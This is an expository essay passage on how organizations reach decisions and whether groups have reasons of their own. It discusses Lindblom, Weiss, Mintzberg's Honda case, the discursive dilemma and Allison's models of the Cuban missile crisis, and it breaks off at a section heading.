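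Lindblom called this *partisan mutual adjustment*, in which decision-makers with different aims adjust to one another without a common goal or anyone in charge of the whole. A group may ignore its effects on others and leave them to adapt, avoid policies that would harm them, or try to influence them through persuasion, bargaining or obstruction. The Pick-Sloan plan for the Missouri River, for example, came out of an exchange of promises between the Army Engineers and the Reclamation Bureau.

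Lindblom also imagines officials deciding how much to spend on inspecting tax returns. Some want the extra revenue, some want to weaken the income tax, and some support the tax but dislike officials prying into people's affairs. Some level of inspection will emerge, but Lindblom insists that it is not a joint judgement about how much privacy the revenue is worth, since nobody made one. An economist could calculate the value of privacy implied by the policy, and the figure might be useful, but it would not be anyone's reason for the policy.

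Lindblom also argued that such policies can be rational taken together even though every participant neglects important values, since the whole need not neglect what each part neglects. His argument depends on a claim he offered as a hypothesis, that any value a group considers important can gain influence somewhere in the political process. This is the weak point of the argument, because toll-road owners have lobbyists, while people who would have used a railway that nobody built may not know they have lost anything.

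### Officials who say they do not decide

If policies form in this way, the people who make them might not remember deciding anything. The sociologist Carol Weiss found this while studying how officials use social science research. *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (Weiss, 1980) reports on interviews with 155 senior people in US federal, state and local mental health agencies. A trial version of the interview asked what kinds of decisions they made in their jobs. The question made so many of them uncomfortable that the researchers asked about "the main functions of your job" instead. One other question still used the word "decisions", and a federal official replied, "Let's leave decisions out and talk about action."

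At every level, these bureau chiefs, deputy directors and heads of hospitals said the real decisions happened elsewhere. Federal officials said Congress set the budget and local agencies decided about services. State officials saw their role as passing money along, and local directors said everyone else's rules left them little choice. People at the top of an agency often felt they were approving what their staff had already settled.

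Weiss used the term *decision accretion* for the way memos, replies to inquiries and edits to draft regulations can build up into a policy, ruling out the alternatives without anyone being aware of deciding. In one of her examples, a local programme phones a federal agency to ask what to do when more people apply than it has places for. A staff member gives off-the-cuff advice. Three more cities call within a few weeks, the staff repeat the advice, and it soon becomes policy. The first answer may have had a reason, though perhaps not a very good one, while the later ones rest on precedent.

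A policy can also form as a side effect. A state agency that runs short of space moves to a suburb with poor public transport, and so ends up with fewer employees from the inner city, even as its equal opportunity office tries to recruit more minority staff. The need for space explains the move, and the move helps explain the change in the workforce, but nobody reduced the number of inner-city employees in order to get more space.

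Weiss also quotes Henry Kissinger on the false records that concealed the American bombing of Cambodia. Kissinger says that officials set up the double bookkeeping for a single strike in March 1969, and that later strikes repeated it "by rote and without a special new decision". That may be true, but Kissinger was defending his own record, and anyone in that position benefits from saying that nobody decided. A claim of decision accretion therefore needs other evidence, such as records showing whether anyone reviewed the procedure before the later strikes.

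The interviews are better evidence of how officials experience their work than of how policies arise. Weiss did not trace particular policies to check whether somebody had decided on them, and she thought many officials underestimated their influence. They would propose something, hear nothing for months and no longer see the connection when a version of it was adopted. She cites Chester Barnard's estimate that moving two telephone poles across a street takes perhaps 10,000 decisions by 100 people, who would recall about half a dozen of them. An official who says "I don't make decisions" may therefore have made many without recognizing or remembering them.

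### How small are the steps?

Budgets offer a way to measure this, since governments record them every year in comparable units. Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky (1966), in *A Theory of the Budgetary Process*, examined the requests and appropriations of 56 non-defence agencies of the United States government from 1947 to 1963. The simplest of their equations were:

*request this year* = *b* × *appropriation last year* + *random disturbance*

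*appropriation this year* = *a* × *request this year* + *random disturbance*

An agency asks for a roughly fixed percentage of what it got last year, and Congress grants a roughly fixed percentage of the request. Simple rules like these fitted most of the agencies closely, once the researchers allowed for occasional changes in the percentages.

Suppose an agency always asks for 10% more than it got last year and Congress always cuts the request by 5%. The budget then grows 4.5% a year (1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045) and doubles in about 16 years. The agency can defend asking for a bit extra and Congress can defend trimming it, but perhaps nobody ever wanted the agency to be twice as big.

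The close fit does not show that officials followed such a rule, since they might have reviewed every programme carefully and still ended up close to last year's figure. A good fit can also hide rare but dramatic changes, because in most years the best predictor of a budget is the previous budget.

Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner therefore pooled the yearly percentage changes from many budget categories and compared their distribution with a bell curve. They found far more tiny and very large changes than a bell curve predicts, and fewer moderate ones. Such a distribution has high *kurtosis*, which is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues reported the same pattern in the budgets of several Western democracies in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009).

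They also argued that the changes follow a mathematical form called a power law, but that claim is less secure. PoliSciData's *Why Log-Log Plots Mislead* summarizes a 2020 paper in which Jones himself, with Matthias Fatke and Christian Breunig, urged caution about finding power laws in budgets. Workman and Thomas (2024) report that researchers also disagree about how best to measure the fat tails. The finding of many tiny changes and a few huge ones does not depend on the power law, because a distribution can have a tall peak and fat tails without following one.

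Jones and Baumgartner attribute the pattern to limited attention. Policymakers receive more signals than they can handle, so they neglect most issues most of the time, and when they turn to one they may have years of neglect to make up for. If this is right, a large change is more likely than a small one to leave a reason behind, since there will have been hearings, speeches and perhaps a scandal. That reason may explain why the government acted when it did, but the size of the change may depend more on how long policymakers had neglected the issue.

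### Conservatism and large turns

Yehezkel Dror objected in 1964 that muddling through suits only conditions in which present policies are mostly satisfactory and the problems and the means of dealing with them change little. He thought that in other conditions it gives officials a respectable excuse for inertia. His objection also applies to the reasons that small steps leave behind, because being slightly better than last year's policy is a good reason for a change only if last year's policy was a good place to start.

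Lindblom replied in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979) that a quick succession of small changes can alter the status quo faster than an occasional large one, partly because small changes provoke less opposition. This answers the charge that small steps cannot produce large changes. Small steps changed the furniture maker's rules for suppliers considerably in five years, but Lindblom's argument does not show that such steps will lead in any particular direction.

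*Lindblom's lament*, a later assessment, says that by then Lindblom could claim with some justification that most policy problems could be handled only by small steps and trial and error. It also suggests that the method he attacked was something of a straw man. His article became a classic but led to little research, which Bendor, in *Incrementalism*, blames partly on readers who misunderstood his aim.

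Amitai Etzioni objected in 1967 that a theory of small steps leaves out the few fundamental decisions, such as going to war or starting a space programme, that set limits on those steps. He proposed "mixed scanning", in which decision-makers survey the whole field roughly and examine only selected parts in detail. The fat tails that Jones and Baumgartner later found support at least his point that large changes happen too often to ignore.

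Etzioni gives the example of the American defence budget, which roughly doubled as a share of national income at the start of the Korean War and did not fall back to its earlier level in the rest of the 1950s. The bargaining in 1958 can explain why the share was slightly higher that year than in 1957. But the records for 1958 will not explain why it was twice as large as in 1949, because by then everyone was arguing about small changes to a level that the war had set.

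## Can a strategy exist that nobody chose?

After five changes to its rules, the furniture maker turned away every small supplier, although nobody there had ever considered doing so. Henry Mintzberg, a Canadian management scholar, would call this a strategy. In the 1970s he defined strategy as a pattern in a stream of decisions, and later as a pattern in a stream of actions, while most people think of it as a plan made before acting. By his definition, Picasso had a strategy when he painted in blue for a few years, and so did the Ford Motor Company when it sold the Model T only in black, whether or not either planned it.

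The definition lets us compare what an organization meant to do with what it did. Suppose the furniture maker's *intended* strategy is to sell tables to hotels and open a shop in Lyon. It does sell tables to hotels, and that part of the plan becomes its *deliberate* strategy. It never opens the shop, so that part remains *unrealized*. Meanwhile, its salespeople accept one order after another for hospital cabinets, until these bring in a third of its revenue. Nobody planned to sell to hospitals, so this is an *emergent* strategy. The *realized* strategy is everything the company ended up doing consistently, in this case selling to hotels and hospitals.

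Mintzberg and Waters (1985), in *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*, set strict conditions for the pure forms. A strategy is purely deliberate only if the organization had precise intentions before it acted, if virtually everyone in it shared those intentions or accepted them from the leaders, and if it then carried them out exactly, with no interference from markets, technology or politics. A purely emergent strategy requires consistent action over time without any intention to produce that consistency. Mintzberg and Waters expected both to be rare, since plans seldom survive intact and somebody somewhere usually intends something. They arranged eight types of strategy between the two extremes, here from the most deliberate to the most emergent:

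| Type | How the pattern forms | Where an intention might be found |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | Leaders make detailed plans and enforce them with formal controls | In the plans |
| Entrepreneurial | One person in charge follows a personal vision | In that person's head, perhaps nowhere else |
| Ideological | Members act on beliefs they all share | In almost any member |
| Umbrella | Leaders set limits or broad targets, and others act within them | With the leaders for the limits, with others for the rest |
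| Process | Leaders control matters such as hiring and structure, and leave the content to others | With the leaders for who chooses, with others for what they choose |
| Unconnected | One part of the organization goes its own way | In that part, if anywhere |
| Consensus | People adjust to each other until they are all doing much the same | With individuals, but only for their own actions |
| Imposed | Outsiders or circumstances leave little choice | Outside the organization, or nowhere |

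An unconnected strategy can be emergent for the top managers and deliberate for the people who carry it out, so it makes little sense to ask whether a strategy was intended without saying by whom. People can also form an intention after the strategy has begun to take shape. Mintzberg studied the National Film Board of Canada, which mostly made short documentaries until one of its films ran unexpectedly long. The board turned to cinemas to distribute it and so learned how to market a feature film. Other film-makers took up the idea, and eventually the board was making features regularly. Each film-maker could have said why they wanted to make a long film, but that would not explain why the board had moved from short documentaries into features.

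### Honda in America

The best-known argument over whether a strategy was deliberate concerns Honda's motorcycles. British makers' share of the American market fell from 11% in 1968 to 1% in 1974, when Honda had 43%. The British government asked the Boston Consulting Group to explain the decline and published the group's report in 1975.

The consultants relied on the *experience curve*, the idea that the cost of making something falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If the percentage is 20, a motorcycle that costs $250 to make after the first 100,000 will cost $200 after 200,000 and $160 after 400,000. According to the consultants, the Japanese makers had produced small motorcycles in huge volumes at home, used the resulting low costs to enter foreign markets, and then moved up to larger machines.

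The report contained little evidence that this was a plan. The consultants had no figures for Honda's costs and inferred them from falling prices. Mair (1999) also points out in *Learning from Japan* that the report had only two short passages on how Honda entered the American market. Much of the detail that made Honda look far-sighted came from a Harvard case study based on the report.

Richard Pascale, who had studied Japanese management, doubted that Honda had been so single-minded. He interviewed the managers who had set up its American subsidiary and published their story in 1984. Kihachiro Kawashima, who ran the subsidiary, told him they had "no strategy other than the idea of seeing if we could sell something". Kawashima and Takeo Fujisawa, Honda's chief strategist, had not discussed profits or a deadline for breaking even. The team arrived in 1959 with equal numbers of four models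 and expected the larger ones to sell best. When those began to break down on American roads, Kawashima had to recall them, which left him with the smallest, the 50cc Super Cub. *Decision-Making by Precedent and the Founding of American Honda* (Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron, 2016) reports that the subsidiary sold 1,315 motorcycles in 1960 and 227,600 in 1965. Mintzberg considered this a clear case of emergent strategy and argued that proper planning would have eliminated the small motorcycle at the outset.

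Pascale's evidence is what people remembered more than twenty years later, when they knew how well things had turned out. Some of their recollections conflict. Kawashima told Pascale that the department store Sears had offered to sell Honda's motorcycles. Takayuki Kobayashi, his head of sales, remembered an offer from Montgomery Ward and none from Sears. In a 1998 interview, Kawashima mentioned both.

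A disagreement about the advertising slogan "You meet the nicest people on a Honda" matters more here, because it concerns what Kawashima wanted at the time. In Pascale's version, he favoured a different campaign and the director of sales had to persuade him. According to Honda's company history, *Establishing American Honda Motor Co.*, Kawashima "knew right away that it would work".

The same history agrees with Pascale that the Super Cub became the main product only because the larger machines had failed. This gives his account some support, but not independent support, since both draw on Kawashima's memories. The history also describes intentions that Pascale leaves out. The subsidiary aimed to sell 1,000 motorcycles a month, and Fujisawa overruled Kawashima's advice to start in Southeast Asia, arguing that a product that succeeded in America would succeed anywhere. If that is right, the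 decision to enter America had an operative reason, even if nobody had intended to win the market with the Super Cub. Honda's *Cub Stories* claims more broadly that there was "always sound reasoning" behind the company's seemingly foolhardy challenges, but companies tend to write such things after a success, and they are weak evidence of what anyone thought beforehand.

Some evidence suggests that even the Super Cub's success was partly deliberate. Mair cites a report that Fujisawa meant the Super Cub to be a competitive weapon in the United States from the start. Fujisawa also built a factory to mass-produce it cheaply, which he called an opportunity to create an "international Honda". Honda's leaders had therefore worked for low costs from high volume, as the consultants supposed, but this does not show that they had planned how to sell the machines in America.

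The answer also depends on when the account ends. In 1966 Honda's American sales fell from about 20,000 motorcycles a month to 8,000, and at one point to 2,000. Honda recovered with larger motorcycles, which its managers had originally expected to sell. Richard Rumelt, another strategy scholar, concluded in 1996 that the consultants' data could not prove intention, and that Pascale's data could not rule out a coherent logic behind the whole expansion from 1960 to 1980. The evidence does not support a single verdict on Honda's strategy, but it is reasonably good for some of the separate choices. For instance, Fujisawa chose the American market, while broken engines largely explain why Honda relied on the Super Cub early on.

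Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron examined one choice that fits neither story well. In about the spring of 1960, Montgomery Ward offered to sell 650 Super Cubs a year, about half of the subsidiary's sales that year. Kawashima refused without consulting Fujisawa, so he was not following an order, and he was hardly seizing an opportunity. Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron argue that he was following Fujisawa's example. In Japan, Fujisawa had given up profitable business with a large machinery maker because Honda would have had to adapt to the maker's production plans. Kobayashi likewise recalled that the American team did not want to rely on a big distributor.

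They consider such a choice neither deliberate nor emergent, because Kawashima acted on an intention that Fujisawa never formed but plausibly would have. The scheme of eight types may cover such a choice better than they allow. According to Honda's history, Fujisawa had already decided that the company should build its own sales network in America. If so, Kawashima acted within a limit Fujisawa had set, which is an umbrella strategy. The argument from precedent is also weaker for Kawashima's later demand that dealers pay before delivery. Neither man explained that decision in the interviews, so the argument rests on its resemblance to what Fujisawa had done in Japan.

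### Do researchers need decisions at all?

Mintzberg and Waters came to doubt the word "decision" in the original definition. In *Does Decision Get in the Way?* (1990), they argued that "decision" is a construct that researchers bring to their material and may not find there. Their own studies of strategy had mostly tracked actions, such as opening shops and making films. To treat these actions as decisions, they had to assume that somebody had made a commitment beforehand. Langley and colleagues, including Mintzberg, later attacked this assumption at greater length.

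Two British researchers replied in the same journal. Andrew Pettigrew began his career by studying how a company chose its computers, then spent years following change at the chemical firm ICI. He was interested in choices as parts of longer processes of change, which he thought researchers should study in context. Richard Butler, who had helped to study 150 major decisions in British organizations, defended research on decisions, though he agreed it could be misused.

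Researchers who start with actions need not presume a decision behind each one. But a list of actions would have missed Kawashima's refusal of Montgomery Ward, after which the subsidiary went on as before. Choosing not to do something often leaves no action to record, and it may be the choice for which people had the clearest reason. It is safer to begin with what the organization did, look for evidence that somebody committed to it, and ask separately what people turned down.

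### A company that nobody designed

The people in charge of an organization may know little about how its everyday work gets done. Huising (2019), in *Moving off the Map*, studied employees who had joined teams set up to redesign their organizations. The aim was to explain why, when the projects ended, some returned to their old jobs as planned, but others left successful careers to work on organizational change, often elsewhere. The study was inductive, so Huising built the explanation from the employees' experiences instead of starting with a hypothesis.

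The teams' task was to map how work actually passed through the organization, from raw materials to finished goods. Before they began, they had thought of the organization as something stable that somebody had designed on purpose. While mapping, they came to see that people were continuously producing it through their dealings with one another. According to One Useful Thing's essay *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can*, the teams found that some processes produced things nobody used, that different people unknowingly did the same work, and that things got done by odd, semi-official routes. The essay also suggests that AI agents might cope with such undocumented processes without anyone mapping them.

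Some team members still hoped that one or two people at the top understood all this. When one manager took the chief executive through the map, the chief executive put his head on the table and said, "This is even more fucked up ..." Huising reports that he admitted the operation was out of his control and that his grasp of it had been imaginary. Chief executives have a strong incentive to claim that they designed their organizations, so his admission is fairly good evidence that he hadn't designed this one.

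People may still have designed parts of an organization even if nobody designed the whole. A map shows how work runs now, but not how it came to run that way. A weekly report that no one reads may have been started ten years ago for someone who had a good reason to want it and has since retired. Organizations that set up teams to redesign themselves may also have been more disorganized than most. In *Can you know too much about your organization?*, a shorter article from the same year, Huising asks readers whether they would find a deliberate strategy in their own organization or years of "patches, workarounds, political truces, and shadow systems". Each of these could have had a reason. Two departments that agree to keep separate customer records to end a quarrel know why they are doing it, even if the company as a whole has no reason to keep two sets.

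### Is the pattern only in the observer's eye?

If a strategy is a pattern, somebody has to notice it, and a determined observer can find a pattern in almost anything. Researchers choose which actions to count, how to group them, and what period to cover. Mair reviewed seven interpretations of Honda, several of which contradicted one another, and concluded that the analysts seemed to "see only what they want to see".

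The economist John Kay goes further in *Driving through the spin on Hondas big success* (2004), writing that "there is no true story and no point in debating what it might be". His lesson, which he thinks holds whether Honda succeeded by planning or by luck, is that a company with a distinctive capability can do very well if it develops innovative products and finds the right way to sell them. But whether Fujisawa told Kawashima to concentrate on the Super Cub is a question of fact, even if nobody can settle it now. Anyone who asks for Honda's reason is asking about facts of that kind, though Kay's lesson may satisfy a manager who only wants to imitate Honda.

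The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in "Real Patterns" (1991) that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern. Suppose 40 firms with expected sales below €80,000 have applied to supply the furniture maker, and it has turned them all away. "It takes no small suppliers" is shorter than a list of 40 refusals, and it also predicts that the next small firm to apply will be turned away. Anyone can check that prediction, so the pattern doesn't just depend on how somebody chooses to look at the company.

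Honda's entry into America does less well on this test because it happened once and involved only a handful of major choices, which many short descriptions fit about equally well. Dennett also accepted that the same data can contain more than one real pattern, so even a long record may not settle every dispute between observers. The test also doesn't show whether anyone intended the pattern, since a purchasing director's secret plan would have produced the same 40 refusals. To find out, the hinge firm's owner would have to learn who proposed each change to the rules and what they expected it to do.

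## If every member has reasons, does the group have one?

The furniture maker had no reason for refusing small suppliers, which is not very surprising, since nobody there ever considered whether to refuse them. It is more surprising that a committee can meet to settle one question, hear the arguments and vote, and still have no reason for its verdict, even if every member has one.

The usual example is a court of three judges deciding a claim for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct breached it, and not otherwise. The judges vote as follows:

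| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The defendant wins by two votes to one. Judge B votes for the defendant on the ground that there was no breach, and Judge C on the ground that there was no valid contract. But the court rejects each of these grounds by two votes to one. Judges B and C do agree that either the contract or the breach was missing, but that only restates the verdict.

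Lindblom's legislators also voted the same way for different reasons, but no majority had rejected those reasons. Here, Judges B and C each think the other's reason is wrong.

The court could instead vote only on the two premises, contract and breach, and apply the law to the results. Each premise wins a majority, so the defendant loses, although two of the three judges think the defendant should win. The court can then give a reason for its verdict, but only Judge A believes both premises.

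The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager (2004), who first described the problem, call it the *doctrinal paradox* and say it arises where "reasons and outcomes pull apart". The philosopher Philip Pettit calls the general version the *discursive dilemma*, because it can affect any group that must answer several connected questions.

### An impossibility theorem

A different voting rule would not remove the problem. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) considered every possible rule for combining members' judgments on connected questions into group judgments. They assumed that each member is perfectly rational and required the same of the group. The group's judgments must be *complete* (for every claim, it accepts either the claim or its denial), *consistent* (it never accepts both) and *deductively closed* (it accepts whatever follows from what it accepts).

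List and Pettit then set three conditions for the rule. *Universal domain* requires it to work for any combination of rational views the members might hold. *Anonymity* means that it makes no difference who holds which view. *Systematicity* means that the group's judgment on a claim depends only on what the members think of that claim, and in the same way for every claim. They proved that no rule can meet all three conditions and always produce rational group judgments.

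The court shows why. Two judges accept that there was a contract, two accept that there was a breach, and two accept that there was not both a contract and a breach. Since each claim has two supporters, anonymity and systematicity require the court to accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept that there was both a contract and a breach. That implies there was a contract, which the court has not accepted. The proof extends to larger courts with an odd number of judges by adding pairs, one judge who accepts both premises and one who rejects both. With an even number, a tie is enough to make these conditions conflict.

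Systematicity is the easiest of the conditions to question, and List and Pettit admit it is demanding. A court has a good reason to treat liability differently from contract and breach, since the law makes liability depend on them. So the theorem leaves room for groups to be rational if they give up at least one of its conditions, and what a group gives up affects where an outsider should look for its reason.

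If a group gives up anonymity and lets one person decide, the reason to look for is that person's. List and Pettit think many companies do something like this when they rely on the directors to keep the company's views coherent.

A group can also do without universal domain if its members can be arranged in a row so that, on every question, all those who say yes are at one end and all those who say no are at the other. With an odd number of members, majority voting then gives the group the views of the person in the middle. These are coherent, so the group's verdict comes with premises that a majority accepts. Discussion may bring members' views into this pattern, but a group can't count on it.

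Giving up completeness means accepting only claims with very broad support. With *k* claims to decide, the group's judgments will be consistent if it accepts a claim only when more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support it. The court has three claims before it (contract, breach, and both together), so each would need more than two-thirds of the votes, and all three judges would have to agree. They don't all agree on any of the claims, so the court would reach no judgment on any of them, including who wins.

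List and Pettit consider one remaining way out practical, which is to give up systematicity by voting on some claims and deriving the others from them. The group could vote on the premises, for example, but it would first have to agree which claims are the premises, and logic does not settle that. A group that feels sure of its conclusion could just as well keep it and drop a premise. Whoever decides which questions the group votes on may therefore also decide what reason the group will have.

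Hedden (2019), in *Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality*, argues that what a group ought to believe depends on the group's own evidence and not on its members' beliefs, so there is no need for a rule to combine their views. That may be a better standard for judging a court, but someone who wants to know why the court ruled as it did still has to find out how the three judges' views led to one verdict.

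### A reason that nobody accepts

Voting on premises can commit a group to something that every member opposes. In an example that Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, develops, the employees who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to pay for protection against electric shocks. They agree to do it if the danger is serious, the measure would work and they can bear the loss of pay. With three employees, the votes might look like this:

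| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If they vote on the premises, they will give up the rise. The chair can announce this as the company's intention even though no employee intends it. The company will also have a good reason, that the danger is serious and they can afford a measure that works, but no employee believes all of it.

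Few groups vote on premises so neatly. People often agree on what to do without agreeing why, and then they have no shared premises to vote on. Pettit answers that past decisions can become premises. Suppose a political party votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to spend more on everything else. One member wants lower spending elsewhere to pay for defence, another wants to cut defence and spend more elsewhere, and a third wants to raise taxes and spend more on both. Each member's budget balances, but if the party settles each question by majority vote, it will promise to spend more on everything without raising taxes.

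Pettit thinks a party that did this regularly would become a laughing stock, so a party will usually let the earlier votes settle the later question. It will then cut other spending, against the wishes of two of its three members. Its reason is that it has promised to spend more on defence and not to raise taxes, though only one member favoured both promises.

Pettit's argument is about what a group must do to be taken seriously, and he does not show how often groups do it. He acknowledges that they sometimes revise an earlier commitment or live with an inconsistency. Large organizations may find it fairly easy to live with inconsistency, since different people look after the different commitments. For example, the state agency in Weiss's study moved away from the inner city while its equal opportunity office was trying to hire more minority staff.

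*More votes, more irrationality* (2019) gives pragmatic arguments for voting only on the outcome, contrary to much of the scholarly literature. Such a vote respects what members think should happen, but anyone who later asks for the group's reason has only the members' separate reasons to go on.

### Summaries, agents and fictions

Philosophers disagree about whether a reason like the party's belongs to the party itself. On a *summative* view, a group's reasons are just a summary of its members' reasons. Anthony Quinton held this kind of view about group attitudes in general. He wrote that to call the industrial working class determined to resist anti-union laws is to say that all or most industrial workers are. This view has the advantage of assuming nothing beyond people and their thoughts, and it gives investigators a method, which is to ask the members.

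The summative view has difficulty explaining a group's reason when members hold the same belief for different reasons. *Group Belief for a Reason* (Brown 2022) describes a museum with 100 guards, 60 of whom have good grounds for believing that some guard is planning a theft. Twenty of them suspect Albert, twenty suspect Bernard and twenty suspect Cecil. No single suspicion is common enough to be the group's reason. If the group's reason combines all three suspicions, no guard accepts it. The combined reason also gives the wrong prediction about how the group's belief would change with new evidence. Someone who suspected all three men would still expect a theft after learning that Albert and Bernard were innocent. But only the twenty guards who suspect Cecil would still expect one, so most of the group would no longer hold the belief.

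A defender of the summative view could reply that the guards share a belief but not a reason for it. Brown finds this unsatisfying because the group still seems justified in its belief. Still, "they agreed, but for different reasons" may be a complete description of what happened, and it fits the three judges well.

*Realists* hold that some groups are agents with reasons of their own. The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a company has an internal decision structure, consisting of an organization chart and rules for which decisions count as the company's. This structure turns what employees do within it into corporate decisions with corporate reasons. In Pettit's version, a group is an agent if it keeps its judgments and intentions consistent over time and people can hold it to them. The best argument for realism is that the employee-owned company and the party follow premises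 that explain their conduct, even though a survey of their members' opinions would lead one to expect the opposite conduct.

Many critics object that a company has no mind. Tallant and Pouryousefi, in *From Trust to Corporate Agency*, argue that companies really are agents because people talk about trusting them, and trust generally requires a moral agent. This is better evidence of how people treat companies than of what companies are. Silver, in *Group Action Without Group Minds*, tries to explain how a group can act without having a mind of its own. On this account, acting on a reason depends on being sensitive to it, and a group's members can supply that sensitivity much as beliefs and desires do in a person. Silver also describes the critics' reply that members may merely act as if the group had formed an intention.

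Some philosophers think that description is good enough. In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) argues that group agency can be a useful fiction, but that the real agents are individuals. The strongest support for this comes from strategic voting. In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen points out that members often have an incentive to misreport their views on premises to get the conclusion they want. Employee A, for instance, thinks the danger is serious but does not want to give up the pay rise. If A votes that the danger is *not* serious, that premise fails by two votes to one and everyone keeps the rise. The minutes will then record a reason that two of the three employees think is false. A's motives would explain the decision better than the company's beliefs.

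But a false premise can still matter once it is in the minutes. If the employees ask for a cheaper safety measure next year, somebody may remind them that they voted that the danger was not serious, and the request may fail because of it. An account that mentioned only what each employee privately believed would miss this. A fictionalist can include the minutes in the explanation as something that individuals read and felt bound by. The disagreement with the realist is then mostly about what to call the group, and a reconstruction can leave it open. Butterfill (2025) argues that rival accounts of shared intention each fit some cases that the others do not, and the same may be true of group reasons.

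### A procedural test

To explain what an organization did, we can treat a group as having its own reason to the extent that a procedure fixes its premises and those premises constrain its later choices. The procedure can be a vote, delegation to one person or a settled practice. A premise constrains a choice if it leads the group to do something its members would not otherwise have chosen, as the party's promises did in September.

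Some orderly decisions fail this test. The philosopher Michael Bratman imagines a company that sends medical supplies to a certain country. Some of its people want to reduce suffering, some want to keep promises to donors, and others want to meet a legal requirement or support the local government. The company's procedures produce an intention to send the supplies, but nothing requires the company to choose among these reasons, so it has no reason of its own for what it intends.

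A company can write a reason into a decision without acting for that reason. Brown (2025), in *Bratman on institutional agency*, gives the example of an oil company that reduces its activity in a river delta, officially to protect birds. It may have adopted that purpose only because green investors are good for profits, and it may even make sure that the birds benefit in case the investors check. A company can also act for a reason it hasn't written down. Two companies might adopt the same green policy without saying why, and if one of them has often accepted lower returns for the sake of the environment, it is reasonable to think that it did so again.

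Brown's oil company is also a problem for the procedural test, because the official premise does constrain what the company does in the delta. We can learn more from cases where birds and profits conflict. If the investors lost interest and the company went back to drilling, the premise that had constrained it all along was profit. If no such case has come up, the evidence may not settle the matter. A company might also act on a reason that no procedure adopted. Brown thinks a group's reason is whatever causes its belief or action in the right way, and that this can differ from every member's reason. All the key people in a company might believe, on the evidence, that it isn't polluting a river, while the company holds that view because a clean-up would be expensive. The test would miss such a reason unless putting costs first had become a settled practice. No theory has yet dealt with all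 these cases, and *Group motivation* (Brown 2022) raises problems for both summative accounts and their rivals.

*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* proposes a way to measure how much a court's stated reasons constrain later cases. When the US Supreme Court faces a discursive dilemma, its stated premises may have only minority support. If these premises carry as much weight in later cases as reasoning that a majority supported, this suggests that the court has a mind of its own. If they carry less weight, the court's view is better understood as that of most of its judges.

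The processes described in earlier sections do unequally well on the test:

| Process | Does a procedure fix the premises? | Do they constrain later choices? |
|---|---|---|
| Garbage can, by resolution | Not usually, though people work on a known problem | Only if somebody adopts the solution as a rule |
| Garbage can, by oversight or flight | No | No |
| A tax that legislators support for different reasons | No, they agree only on the tax | No, though the tax itself may |
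| Phone advice that becomes policy | No | The advice does, but not the reason for it |
| A budget based on last year's | No | Last year's figure does, but not the reason for it |
| A planned strategy | Yes | Yes, if managers enforce the plan |
| An umbrella strategy | Yes, for the limits | Yes, but only within those limits |
| A fully emergent strategy | No | No |

Kawashima's refusal to sell Honda's motorcycles through a big retailer may pass this test. If Honda's history is right that Fujisawa had already decided on an independent sales network, that decision led Kawashima to turn down a large order.

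The furniture maker's rules for suppliers show how a company can adopt a reason and still not act on it. The company exempted small suppliers from the financial check to spare them the visits. Its next change was new payment software, which blocked the exempt suppliers. If the reason for the exemption had constrained that change, the software would have let them through.

The hinge firm's owner could apply the test to any explanation he receives. Suppose the company says it stopped buying his hinges because he delivered late. He could ask whether it had ever required its suppliers to deliver on time, and whether it had dropped any other firm for lateness when keeping it would have been more convenient. If the company still buys screws from someone who delivers later than he did, and nobody can explain the difference, late deliveries may have been one manager's reason, but they were probably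 not the company's.

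## Why do rival explanations of the Cuban missile crisis all seem to fit?

The hinge firm's owner has very little evidence, so several explanations fit it. Historians of the Cuban missile crisis have far more, including recordings of the meetings in which American leaders worked out what to do, memoirs from both sides and some of the Soviet files, but they still explain the American response in several ways.

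In the summer and autumn of 1962, the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba, within range of the United States. An American U-2 spy plane photographed them on 14 October, and President Kennedy learned of them two days later. He gathered about fifteen advisers, known as ExCom, who spent most of a week comparing possible responses. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade to keep more weapons from reaching Cuba, and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles already there. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October. In return, Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and secretly to withdraw American Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

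The political scientist Graham Allison explained the blockade three times over, using a different model of government each time. He did this first in the 1968 paper that describes the textbook picture of choice, and then in a 1969 article and a 1971 book, *Essence of Decision*. His rational model is that textbook picture, with the nation as a single decision-maker. His organizational model treats a government as a loose alliance of large organizations that follow their own procedures. His bargaining model treats it as a group of officials with different jobs, interests and amounts of power. Allison set out what an analyst does with each:

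| Model | What the analyst explains | What the analyst asks | How the analyst reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | A choice by the nation | Why did the nation decide to do this? | If it did this, it must have had a goal that this served |
| Organizational | The output of organizations | Which organizations produced which parts of what happened? | If they did this today, they must have had procedures for it yesterday |
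| Bargaining | The result of bargaining among officials | Who bargained with whom to produce the key decisions? | If the nation did this, it was the result of bargaining |

Allison compared the analyst to someone who watches a chess game on a screen and sees only the moves. The watcher will assume that one player is following a plan, but the same moves might come from several organizations, each moving its own pieces by routine, or from several players bargaining over every move.

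### Three explanations of the blockade

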